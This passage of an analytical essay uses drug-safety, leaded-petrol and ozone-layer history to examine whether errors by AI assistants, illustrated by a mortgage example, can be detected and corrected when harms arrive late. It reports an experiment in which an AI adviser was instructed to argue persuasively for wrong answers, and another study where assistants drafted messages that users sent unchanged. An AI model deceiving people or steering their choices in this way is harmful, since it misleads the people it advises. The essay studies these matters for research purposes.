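The first strong hint came from the VIGOR trial, whose results were available by May 2000. VIGOR compared a high dose of rofecoxib with naproxen, an older painkiller, in people with rheumatoid arthritis, and more of those on rofecoxib had heart attacks. The trial had no placebo group, so rofecoxib might have caused heart attacks, or naproxen might have prevented them by making blood less likely to clot. The difference might also have been chance. Pooled results from 23 trials with more than 28,000 patients showed no significant increase in risk compared with placebo, but those patients contributed about 14,000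 patient-years, or roughly half a year each.

A second trial, APPROVe, settled whether rofecoxib was harmful. It mainly tested whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel, but the researchers also planned to monitor heart problems. They gave 1,287 people 25 mg a day and 1,299 people a placebo, for up to three years. Committees that did not know who had taken the drug reviewed each suspected blood clot. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports confirmed clots in 46 people on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years, a relative risk of 1.92 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). The trial stopped on 30 September 2004, two months early, and Merck withdrew the drug worldwide, more than four years after VIGOR.

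The two drugs differ in how much a single case reveals:

| | DES and clear-cell cancer | Rofecoxib and blood clots |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed people followed | 4,652 | 1,287 |
| People affected | 4 | 46 |
| Expected without the drug | 0.1 | about 24 |
| Share of cases due to the drug | about 97% | about 48% |

The last figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 16% to 68%. But even an exact figure would not show which of the 46 people would have had a clot anyway. Once the link is known, a doctor who sees a patient with the rare cancer can be nearly sure of the cause, but a doctor who sees a heart attack in a rofecoxib user can't be. A common harm can be traced to a drug only by comparing groups, and the comparison doesn't show whether the drug caused the harm in a particular patient.

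### When the rofecoxib risk began

Bresalier and colleagues reported that clots were about as common on rofecoxib as on placebo for the first 18 months, affecting 22 people on the drug and 20 on placebo. In the second 18 months, 24 people on rofecoxib and 6 on placebo had clots. If the risk really began at 18 months, people who had taken the drug for a few weeks had little to worry about.

These counts only weakly support that conclusion. The researchers chose the 18-month split after seeing the data. The confidence interval for the relative risk in the first period ran from 0.64 to 2.15, so it did not rule out a doubled risk from the start. Much of the later contrast came from a fall in the placebo group's rate, from 1.13 to 0.38 per 100 patient-years. The rate on rofecoxib rose only from 1.33 to 1.71. If the placebo rate had stayed at 1.13, the later relative risk would have been about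 1.5 instead of 4.45.

The paper also reported a test of whether the relative risk changed over time, with a P value of 0.01. In 2006 the journal published a correction. The analysis plan had called for a different version of the test, which gave 0.07, and the authors withdrew their statements that the risk rose only after 18 months. Other evidence suggested that the risk began earlier. A case-control study of people aged 65 and over had found a higher risk of heart attack only in the first 90 days of use. In APPROVe, heart failure became more common on rofecoxib after about five months, and blood pressure rose within four weeks, although this rise did not explain the clots.

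So a randomised trial with more than 2,500 people could not establish when the harm began. In the mortgage example, everyone knows that onset takes 36 months, but an operator will usually have to guess the onset time from the complaints it receives. If the guess is too long, the operator will ignore early cases, and if it is too short, the operator will declare a choice safe too soon.

### Why trials miss rare and late harms

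Regulators approve drugs on evidence from trials that are usually too small and too short to find such harms. Most trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist's report on a 2017 study by Nicholas Downing, Joseph Ross and colleagues.

A formula called the rule of three gives the limit for rare harms. If *n* patients take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/*n*. To see why, suppose each patient has a risk *p*. The chance that all *n* escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest risk that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases, at the usual 95% level, makes this chance 5%:

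(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A trial of 1,000 patients with no cases of liver failure therefore cannot rule out a risk as high as 3 in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, up to 3,000 of them could suffer liver failure without contradicting the trial.

Daughters exposed to DES had a one in 1,000 risk of the cancer it caused. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case, researchers would have had to think of following the daughters, and then follow 3,000 of them for two decades.

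Common harms need a different calculation, because some cases will appear in any large group. Suppose a six-month trial gives 500 people rofecoxib and 500 a placebo, for 250 patient-years in each group. At the overall APPROVe rates, there would be about four clots on rofecoxib and two on placebo, a difference that very often arises by chance.

### Reports and databases after approval

Much of the search for harms therefore happens after a drug goes on sale. The oldest method is spontaneous reporting, in which doctors, patients and companies report suspected harms to the regulator. Nobody knows how many people took each drug without incident, so the reports alone don't give the rate of harm.

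Disproportionality analysis works around this by comparing drugs within the database. Suppose it holds a million reports, of which 1,000 concern one drug, and 30 of those (3%) mention liver failure. Among the other 999,000 reports, 4,995 (0.5%) mention it. Dividing 3% by 0.5% gives a ratio of 6, which is high enough to investigate but doesn't establish the cause. The drug may go to people whose livers were already failing, or a news story may have prompted a wave of reports.

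The method also depends on someone finding the event odd enough to report. Few doctors would report a heart attack in a 65-year-old as a drug reaction, and a reporting form that covers only the patient's own medicines would miss DES. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) lists reasons why clinicians fail to report even the reactions they see: they don't know how, forget, lack time, or aren't sure the drug was responsible. Patients under-report too.

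Active surveillance looks for harms without waiting for someone to suspect a drug. In 2007 the US Congress instructed the FDA to build such a system, which became Sentinel. The FDA sends a query to insurers and health-care organisations, which run it on their own records of prescriptions and diagnoses and return the results. A query might compare how many new users of two painkillers had a heart attack within a year. This suits the rofecoxib problem, because it counts ordinary heart attacks that no doctor would have reported as a side effect.

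It suits DES much less well. The mother's prescription and the daughter's diagnosis would be in different people's records, two decades apart, and patients who change insurer drop out of the old insurer's data. Where individual records are missing, researchers sometimes use dates instead. *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (White, Weir and colleagues, 2022) used cancer registries covering the US population to compare women born from 1947 to 1971, when doctors were prescribing DES, with women born earlier. Most women born in those years were never exposed, so the comparison dilutes the drug's effect, but an increase in a very rare cancer can still stand out.

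### How long tracing has taken

Onakpoya and colleagues searched for every medicine that companies or regulators had withdrawn because of adverse reactions, and found 462 withdrawn between 1953 and 2013. The median time was 8 years from launch to the first published report of the reaction, 6 years from that report to the first withdrawal, and 18 years from launch to withdrawal. (Medians of separate intervals need not add up.) For drugs launched after 1960, the three medians were 4, 3 and 10 years.

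The first interval corresponds roughly to onset and recognition, and the second to attribution and response. Drugs whose side effects reached print quickly were not withdrawn any faster afterwards, which suggests that earlier warning may not by itself speed up correction. Onakpoya and colleagues attribute the remaining delay partly to the difficulty of establishing cause. Case reports were the best evidence for 71% of the withdrawals, although this share fell to 35% for drugs launched since 2000.

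The improvement over time is probably smaller than it appears from the figures. The researchers' search ended in 2014, so a drug launched in 2005 would be missing from their list if its withdrawal took more than nine years. The list also excludes every drug whose harm nobody has traced, and those may be the slowest cases.

Withdrawals often didn't spread from one country to others. Of the 462 products, 179 were withdrawn in only one country and 43 were withdrawn worldwide. The researchers lacked data on where regulators had approved the products, so some of the 179 may never have been on sale elsewhere. But harmful drugs also tended to stay on sale longer in Africa, where few countries had well-developed systems for monitoring side effects. Similarly, many operators can build products on the same AI model, and when one operator corrects a shared error in its own product, the others' products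 don't change.

Withdrawal is also an unusual response. According to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017), Downing and colleagues followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 for a median of 11.7 years. They found 123 safety events: 61 prominent boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and only 3 withdrawals. These events affected 32% of the drugs. For the affected drugs, the first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

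That is about 50 months, compared with 42 in the mortgage example, even though the drug field has mandatory trials, regulators and reporting systems. Without comparable institutions, operators of AI assistants probably will not trace late harms much faster, although some advantages of software could help them.

### Tracing the choices of an AI assistant

Many companies sold DES, which later complicated the daughters' lawsuits, but it was the same substance whoever made it, so investigators could identify the exposure. An AI assistant is less uniform, because its underlying model, its instructions and its notes about each user can all vary. Two borrowers who type the same request on the same day may receive different loans. To identify what a borrower was exposed to, an operator has to log the model version, instructions and stored notes for each choice.

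Even then, the investigator needs to identify the borrowers who the assistant inferred wanted the lowest payment, though they had not said so. A list of everyone who took the mortgage would mix good choices with bad ones, because the same loan suits a borrower who wants low payments and harms one who wants to move. DES investigators did not have this problem, because the drug's danger to a patient's daughter did not depend on what the patient wanted.

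Operators could have better records than doctors did. Herbst and his colleagues relied on what mothers remembered from around twenty years earlier, while a saved conversation preserves the request word for word. But the conversation may not show what the assistant assumed. If the assistant silently assumed that the borrower would not move, the log will contain the request for a "good" mortgage and the recommendation, but an investigator will have to work out the assumption. Asking the assistant to write down its assumptions when it makes the choice would help, provided that they are the ones that influenced the recommendation.

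Somebody also has to link each choice to its outcome. Sentinel's partners often hold both a patient's prescriptions and the later diagnosis, but the mortgage operator and the lender would have to match their records of individual borrowers, with the borrowers' permission.

An operator can more easily find many similar users when a choice is common. Suppose 10% of borrowers would regret a fixed-rate loan within three years anyway, and the assistant's misreadings raise this to 12%. By the standard sample-size formula, an operator needs about 3,800 borrowers in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An operator arranging 10,000 loans a month can recruit them in one month, but must then wait three years to learn how many regret the loan. An operator arranging 100 a month would need more than six years just to recruit them. For one-off choices, there may be no similar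 users to compare.

The rule of three applies here too. If an operator checks 300 conversations with the borrowers themselves and finds no misreading, the true rate could still be 1%, or 100 loans in every 10,000.

Finding a comparison group may be the hardest part. People who use an assistant probably differ in age, income and confidence from people who don't, so comparing their regrets would mix up those differences with the assistant's errors. Comparing borrowers before and after a change of model avoids some of this, much as White and colleagues' use of dates of birth did, but interest rates will have changed as well. Randomisation is better, and it is easier for an operator than for a drug company. The operator could have the assistant ask a randomly chosen tenth of borrowers whether they might move, then compare their regrets with those of the other borrowers three years later. Nobody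 has to receive a suspect treatment, since the extra question is at worst a bother. The comparison would also pick up harms that look ordinary in each case, as the infertility of DES daughters did, if the operator asks everyone about them. A borrower who looked up the charge and turned down a job would never appear in the lender's records, but could answer a question about it.

The drug record is encouraging in one respect. The FDA acted on the results of Herbst and his colleagues although they didn't know how DES caused cancer, so a correction need not wait for the second half of premise 3, the link from the choice to the misreading. An operator that finds many regrets after one type of loan could make the assistant ask about moving before recommending it, without knowing what went wrong inside the model. Dropping the loan altogether would be a cruder response and would harm the borrowers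 it suited, much as withdrawing a drug takes it away from patients it was helping.

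## How people judge an AI adviser when outcomes come late

An operator can compare the regrets of thousands of borrowers, but each borrower has only their own experience of the assistant. The correctability argument often relies on that experience, assuming that people who notice bad advice will complain, ask for something different or stop using the assistant. Premises 1 and 3 hold in this way only if a person can tell from their own dealings with an AI adviser that its advice is bad, and can work out what was wrong with it. Experiments suggest that people recognize bad advice fairly well if they learn the right answer immediately, and badly if they don't.

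### An adviser that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments on how people's trust in an adviser changes with its record. Participants first answered 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, and gave their confidence in each answer. One question asked on which day a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day is half as big as it is on day 10. The answer is day 9. Each question had two possible answers, and participants got about half the questions right, no better than guessing.

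Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The researchers chose which answer the adviser would defend and allowed it to lie. On the first four questions it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched.

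The 123 students in Experiment 1 saw the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 in Experiment 2 never saw it. In both experiments, the fifth question was one the student felt unsure about. In Experiment 3, the researchers randomly chose which of the 420 students would see the correct answers. The fifth question was now the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the adviser always defended a wrong answer.

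The table shows the share of participants who ended up with the adviser's answer to the fifth question after a conversation.

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Experiment 1: saw correct answers | Experiment 2: did not | Experiment 3: saw correct answers | Experiment 3: did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% | not tested | not tested |
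| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

In Experiment 3, students who saw the correct answers followed the reliable adviser much more often than the unreliable one (67% against 21%). Among students who did not see the answers, the always-wrong adviser persuaded 48% and the always-right adviser 38%. The difference could be chance (*p* = 0.35), so it doesn't show that students preferred the bad adviser, but four wrong answers in a row had not made them any more wary.

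When an adviser with a confirmed perfect record told them to, 67% of students gave up a correct answer that they had been almost certain of. Only 38% did so when nobody had confirmed the adviser's record. Prompt feedback therefore protected people from a bad adviser but made them more likely to accept a good adviser's first mistake. Most people who ask an assistant about a mortgage will already have used it for things they can check straight away, such as a letter or a recipe. If the trust it earns there carries over to the mortgage, quick feedback on small matters could make people more likely to accept mistakes on large ones that take longer to show. Jones and colleagues tested this only between questions of the same kind, so the carry-over from letters to mortgages is a guess.

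### Trust that starts high

Jones and colleagues found that students who never saw a correct answer trusted an adviser about as much as students who had watched it be right four times. The researchers had expected people to be cautious with a new adviser until it had proved itself. Such caution would give some protection while outcomes are pending.

Experiment 4 compared AI advisers with human ones. The researchers recruited adults online and paired each with either GPT-5 or another participant who had to defend an assigned answer. Everyone saw the correct answers. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, 83% of participants sided with an AI adviser and 50% with a human one. By the fifth question, an AI that had always been right persuaded 90% of participants, and one that had been right half the time persuaded 55%. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%,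 a difference that could be due to chance.

So people adjusted their trust in an AI a lot, but mostly downwards and only after seeing it fail. In the mortgage example, the borrower can't see a failure for 36 months. Until then, the borrower is like the students who never saw an answer, and may keep delegating other choices to the assistant, trusting it as much as before.

In all the experiments, participants learned the right answer within moments or not at all, so we can only infer how people react when it comes three years later. The number of errors also matters. The adviser in Experiment 1 fell to 61% only after four known errors in a row. A borrower who takes a new loan every five years and discovers each mistake three years in would need 18 years to see four.

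Assistants that mean well are also wrong only some of the time. If one misreads its principal in 2% of choices, then by the rule of three the principal would need to learn the outcomes of about 150 choices to have a 95% chance of seeing a misreading. It is reasonable to trust an adviser that is right 98% of the time, so general wariness is a poor safeguard. People need a way to tell which pieces of advice rest on a misreading.

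### Rejecting a claim without doubting the adviser

There is reason to hope that people would be better at catching an adviser's misreadings of their wishes than its mistakes on physics puzzles. The questions in these experiments all had correct answers that did not depend on what the participant wanted. But a borrower knows more about their own wishes than the students knew about probability.

The results give this hope some support. Across the four experiments, people with correct answers were harder to mislead when they were more confident. Jones and colleagues estimate that an AI adviser could persuade about 82% of people to abandon a correct answer if they were 50% confident in it, and about 60% if they were 90% confident. So someone who is sure that they may have to move should be better able to resist an assistant that assumes they won't.

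But people can resist an adviser's assumption only if they hear it. Half the students in Experiment 3 saw a single line naming one answer as correct instead of having a conversation. Among those who never saw the real answers, these hints were about as persuasive when false (32%) as when true (25%) on the first four questions. In conversation, the adviser persuaded 81% when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Hearing the reasons apparently gave people something to check. A mortgage assistant that only names a loan is more like the hint. If it added that it chose the loan because the borrower seemed unlikely to move, the borrower could correct it immediately.

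The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. Conversation made people better at telling true claims from false ones, but it also raised the share who accepted a false claim from 32% to 48%.

Catching an error did not make people doubt the adviser either. In Experiment 2, when the adviser disagreed with participants on the first four questions, the always-wrong one persuaded them 53% of the time and the always-right one 83%, so people evidently rejected some of the false claims. Yet on the fifth question the two advisers were equally persuasive. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Similarly, a person who notices that an assistant has misjudged their taste in holidays may not think to ask what it has assumed about their plans to move.

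People were even worse at working out why the adviser was wrong. After Experiment 1, participants rated on a seven-point scale how likely it was that the adviser had made honest mistakes, and how likely it was that somebody had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. The ratings for the always-wrong adviser were 5.7 and 5.9. Participants knew it was often wrong but couldn't tell that the cause was deception rather than error. The borrower who pays the 6,000-pound charge also has to work out why the advice was wrong, and explaining what they want will help only if the adviser misunderstood them.

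Several features of these experiments probably exaggerate the danger. Conversations averaged little more than a minute in Experiment 1, all five took place in one session, and participants earned no money for right answers. Someone about to borrow 200,000 pounds would presumably try harder. The researchers also told the adviser never to change its position. An assistant trying to help would presumably back down more readily when its principal objected. Even so, the AI advisers gave way in 4% of conversations, nearly always when defending a false answer.

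### The credit assignment problem

Jones and colleagues point out that real outcomes are often hard to interpret even when they arrive, because the success of a job application or a business decision depends on much besides the advice. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied how people respond in that situation.

One study analysed data from 26 people who each played a naval strategy game six times. Players commanded five aircraft and had to defend one aircraft carrier while attacking another. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send to defend and another recommended how many to send to attack. The player then chose both numbers. The final score appeared at the end of each game.

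Defence affected players' scores most. Players scored best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending several as soon as the enemy arrived. The timing of attacks made less difference, but after a bad result, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late without changing how they defended. After a good result, they were more likely to keep attacking early. Parakh and Feigh think players blamed losses on too little defence and so held attackers back in reserve, without reconsidering how they used their defenders.

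They compare this to the credit assignment problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. When a reward comes only after a series of actions, the program has to work out how much each action contributed. A simplified version of the game shows why this is hard. A player chooses two numbers at each of seven steps, which makes 14 numbers. Suppose each aircraft sent at a given step adds a fixed but unknown amount to the score:

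score = *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ + … + *a*₁₄*x*₁₄

Here *x* is the number of aircraft sent and *a* is the value of each one. Each game gives one equation, so six games give only six equations for 14 unknowns. Many different explanations therefore fit the results equally well, even if luck plays no part.

Reinforcement learning programs often get around this by learning a second thing, an estimate of how the game is likely to end from any given position. Call it *V*. The program can then credit each decision with the change in the estimate that follows it:

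credit for a decision = *V*(position after) − *V*(position before)

If the expected final score falls from 3 to 1 after a decision, that decision, or bad luck at that moment, lost about two points. When the rewards all come at the end, these changes add up to the difference between the final score and the score expected at the start, so they divide the whole result among the decisions. A network that could see the entire state of play gave the two advisers in the game this kind of help while they were learning, but the human players had only a running score.

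A borrower gets a single result, three years after the choice, with no running estimate before then. Someone who has just paid the charge might blame the lender, fixed rates, the decision to move, the assistant, or the vagueness of their own request. Avoiding that lender doesn't tell the assistant that they want to be free to move, so it may recommend a similar loan from another lender. The charge may also make a choice that was reasonable at the time look careless.

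The game is weak evidence that delay causes people to change the wrong thing. Parakh and Feigh had no comparison group that received immediate feedback on each decision, and the running score gave players some feedback along the way. The opponent's strength also varied from game to game, so some losses were poor evidence about the player's choices. The best defense was defined as whatever had scored best in these games. All 26 players were video game players under 40, and their longest wait for a result was seven minutes. The mortgage example has a much longer delay and more possible causes, so the difficulty should be greater there, but this experiment doesn't show how much greater.

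### What happens after people act on advice

Laboratory tasks show whether people accept advice, but a delayed harm depends on what they do afterwards. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial on this by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In the trial, 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. About 95% of all participants returned for a second survey two to three weeks later.

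Among people who had discussed a personal problem, 75% said they had followed the advice, compared with 60% of those who had talked about hobbies. The researchers also used a model to rate how consequential each piece of advice was, how hard it would be to undo and how long it would take to carry out. More than 60% of people followed high-stakes advice, and they were no less likely to follow it than other advice. This weakens the hope that people will be careful where correction is hardest. In most cases, people had acted within three weeks, long before a delayed harm could appear.

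Well-being was slightly lower in the advice group than in the group that chatted about hobbies straight after the conversation, and there was no difference at the second survey. About 6% to 8% of people in every group had moved into the range that suggests depression or anxiety, so there was no sign of harm from the advice.

That is somewhat reassuring, but two to three weeks is a short time. A person who resigned on the assistant's advice might still be working out their notice. The researchers also blocked replies that a separate model flagged as harmful, and they relied on participants' reports of whether they had followed the advice. Each person had only one conversation, and people were slightly more likely to act on the advice when the assistant had personal details about them (78% against 74%), so assistants that remember months of conversations may have more influence than this one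 did.

*Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalised models affect their users over time, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. But an assistant that has misread someone can have good reasons for its advice, given its mistaken picture of them.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million ordinary conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. They looked for signs that a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgments that were not their own, or acting against their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations and were more common when people discussed relationships and lifestyle. In some, the assistant wrote complete romantic messages and specified when to send them, and users appeared to send them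 unchanged.

Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm more often than to conversations in general. Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations. People may like a reply in the moment that doesn't serve them in the long run, or they may actually want to hand over some decisions. Thumbs-up ratings can't show which explanation is right because they record approval but not what happened next. Some users came back after sending a message the assistant had drafted and said they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The correctability argument depends on late judgments like these. But the researchers could study only single conversations, so they would have missed anyone who regretted a message but didn't mention it there, and they can't tell from these cases how common regret is. Other researchers avoid the wait by showing people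 a simulated outcome and asking them to rate the advice again.

Trials of chatbots designed to improve well-being can last longer. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial of a chatbot that suggests coping strategies to students on three US campuses.

| Study | What the researchers measured | How long after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Whether people switched to the adviser's answer | Immediately |
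| Parakh and Feigh | What players changed in their next game | Minutes |
| Sharma and colleagues | Signs of lost control, thumbs-up ratings, some expressions of regret | Within one conversation |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Whether people said they had followed the advice, and their well-being | 2 to 3 weeks |
| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | Emotional, social and overall well-being | Over 6 weeks |

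None of these studies followed anyone for a year, and the mortgage example requires three years of follow-up. They also don't cover whether people came to regret a choice they had made on an assistant's advice, whether they connected the regret to the advice, or whether they told anyone who could correct the assistant. These questions matter most for premises 1 and 3.

A new survey of the participants in Luettgau and colleagues' trial could begin to answer this. They had their conversations in July 2025, so the survey could already ask about outcomes more than a year later. It would also have a randomised comparison group, as researchers did when they returned to the old DES trial in 1975. But the control group has about 240 people, so the survey would detect only large effects. If 10% of the control group regretted a major decision, the share among the roughly 1,900 people who received personal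 advice would have to be about 17% for the survey to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

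## Harms that persist after the error is found

Suppose a follow-up survey found that people regretted decisions they had made on an assistant's advice, and could trace the regret to a misreading. Premise 4 of the correctability argument then requires that someone can undo the damage or compensate for it. Money can make up for some losses without undoing them. Whether anyone can undo the damage depends largely on how persistent the harm is after its cause has stopped.

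### How harms outlast their causes

A household that pays twice for boiler cover loses eight pounds a month until it cancels the second policy. Harms like this almost stop once the error is corrected, so finding the error is most of the remedy. The harm from rofecoxib was fairly close to this kind. In a 2008 follow-up of the APPROVe trial, John Baron and colleagues found signs that the extra risk of blood clots lasted for about a year after people stopped taking the drug.

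Other harms continue because stopping the assistant does not undo what it has already done. Suppose an assistant looking for a mortgage sends the borrower's phone number and salary to 20 brokers, and the borrower would have objected. The borrower can tell the assistant to stop, but the brokers will keep calling. The assistant's operator has the same problem with the unsuitable mortgages. In the earlier example, the assistant misread 8,400 borrowers before its operator corrected it, and 7,200 of them (86%) pay the charge only after the correction.

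Some harms are permanent. The borrower who turned down a job can no longer take it once the employer has hired someone else. When researchers learned in the 1970s that DES had damaged the daughters' reproductive systems, they could not reverse the damage.

### Leaded petrol

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, a combustion fault that wastes power and can damage the engine. Drivers could hear the improvement at once. US filling stations began selling leaded petrol in 1923.

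People already knew that lead was poisonous, and in 1924 several workers who made the lead additive for gasoline died. The US Surgeon General called a conference the next year, and a committee then examined 252 people, including drivers and garage workers, over about seven months. Its report was a fair account of what so short a study could establish. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer experience might show that small amounts of lead stored in the body eventually cause chronic disease, and it recommended further study.

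By the time there was strong evidence that leaded petrol was harmful, car makers had designed engines around it and refineries had been producing it for half a century. The US Environmental Protection Agency began limiting lead in petrol in the 1970s, and a complete US ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, 98 years after the fuel was first sold anywhere.

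Some harms from leaded petrol lasted much longer than others. Half the lead in a person's blood is gone in about a month. Between national surveys in 1976–80 and 1988–91, the average level in Americans' blood fell by 78%, from 12.8 to 2.8 micrograms per decilitre, mostly because petrol and food cans contained less lead. But bones hold lead for decades and release it slowly, and the soil beside busy roads holds it too.

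Lead's damage to children's brains appears to be permanent. In 2001, Walter Rogan and colleagues reported a trial of 780 young children with raised blood lead. Half received a drug that removes lead from the body, and half received a placebo. The drug lowered the children's blood lead, but three years later they did no better than the placebo group on tests of thinking and behaviour. Someone judging recovery by blood tests alone would have thought the drug had undone the harm.

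### CFCs and the ozone layer

Midgley also led the work that produced the first chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) refrigerant in 1928. CFCs don't burn and are barely toxic, so they were much safer in a kitchen than the gases they replaced. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans and foams.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the same stability would carry CFCs up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and free their chlorine. A chlorine atom (Cl) destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

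Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step frees the chlorine atom to start again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer shields people, animals and plants from ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978 because of Molina and Rowland's theory that they would deplete the ozone layer, before anyone had measured a clear loss. In 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their station each October had fallen by more than a third. Molina and Rowland had identified the right cause but underestimated the harm. They had expected slow thinning rather than a hole because their calculations left out reactions on the surfaces of polar clouds, which release chlorine much faster.

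Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It first required countries only to halve their use of CFCs, and later amendments ended production in rich countries by 1996 and elsewhere by 2010. According to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's World Meteorological Organization, the 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, 79 years after the treaty. Levels of ozone-depleting substances over the Antarctic peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to where they were before the ozone hole.

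A simple model shows why recovery takes so long. Suppose factories release a gas at a constant rate for *T* years, each molecule survives for τ years on average, and the harm in any year is proportional to the amount in the air. The share of the total harm that comes after the factories stop is

share after stopping = τ × (1 − e^(−*T*/τ)) / *T*

One common CFC has an average lifetime of about 100 years. After 40 years of releases, 82% of the harm they will cause is still to come, compared with 2.5% if the gas lasted only one year. But the total harm is proportional to how long the releases continue, so stopping after 30 years instead of 40 avoids a quarter of it. Correction remains worthwhile, although most of the people who benefit live much later.

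Slow recovery also makes it hard to tell whether a correction is working. The 2025 ozone hole was small, missing 36.7 million tons of ozone at its worst, compared with an average of 50.1 million tons for 1990–2010 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, covering 10.5 million square miles at its peak (The Pulse of NH, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). Scientists attribute the difference to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that isolates the cold Antarctic air. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances were still at their 2000 peak. By that estimate, the treaty had shrunk the hole by roughly 9% to 16%, an effect that comparing 2025 with 2026 would hide completely.

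An operator that corrects its mortgage assistant would face the same difficulty. In the example, 200 borrowers a month keep paying the charge for three years after the correction. Anyone who looked only at the number of charges would conclude that the correction had failed, and might replace a good rule with a worse one. To tell whether the correction worked, the operator would have to count charges by the month each borrower took out the loan.

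Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research which found that space debris and rising emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. Even so, the Montreal Protocol is widely considered the most successful environmental treaty. Someone found the cause before the harm was obvious, governments agreed to act, and the correction worked, yet recovery over the Antarctic will still have taken most of a century.

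### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what needs changing. By the time they know, the economy relies on it so much that change is slow and expensive. In 1925 a ban on leaded petrol would have cost little, but the committee couldn't show that the fuel was harmful. By the 1970s researchers had much better evidence, but by then a ban meant redesigning engines and refineries.

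Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this. He advised decision-makers to assume that they might be wrong and to prefer choices whose mistakes they could discover quickly and cheaply and correct at little cost. He called such decisions corrigible, the word Christiano later used for AI systems. In the mortgage example, the assistant is corrigible in Christiano's sense, since it accepts correction and helps its principal to correct it, but its decision was not corrigible in Collingridge's sense.

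Following this advice can cost money, because commitment often brings financial benefits. A lender offers a lower rate because the borrower agrees to stay. A firm that leases its machines by the month can stop at short notice, but may never produce as cheaply as a rival that buys a factory. Collingridge's rule is most useful when people know little about the consequences, and is a poor guide when they know a lot. Many borrowers know they will not move for five years, and an assistant that always steered them to the flexible loan would cost them money.

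The dilemma is also less strict than it sounds. Molina and Rowland warned of the harm 11 years before anyone reported the ozone hole, because they understood the chemistry well enough to predict it. Unlike a national fuel supply, a mortgage doesn't become more entrenched as other people take out the same loan, so an operator can easily change what it recommends next month. For the borrower, though, the decision becomes expensive to change on the day of signing.

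### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed the value of avoiding an irreversible action. In their example, the owner of wild land could develop it now or later, when they would know more about the benefits of preserving it. Arrow and Fisher showed that, because development is permanent and preservation leaves the choice open, an owner who expects to learn more should be more reluctant to develop than a simple comparison of average benefits suggests, even if the owner doesn't mind risk.

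In a variation on the mortgage example, the five-year fixed loan saves the borrower 50 pounds a month, or 3,000 pounds over the full term, compared with a flexible loan with no exit charge. There is a 40% chance that the borrower will have to move after three years and pay a 6,000-pound exit charge. The loan will have saved 1,800 pounds by then, so the net loss would be 4,200 pounds. The borrower will find out within a year whether the move is coming, and could still get the same fixed rate then.

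| Choice | If the borrower stays (60%) | If the borrower moves (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix now | +3,000 | −4,200 | +120 |
| Stay flexible for five years | 0 | 0 | 0 |
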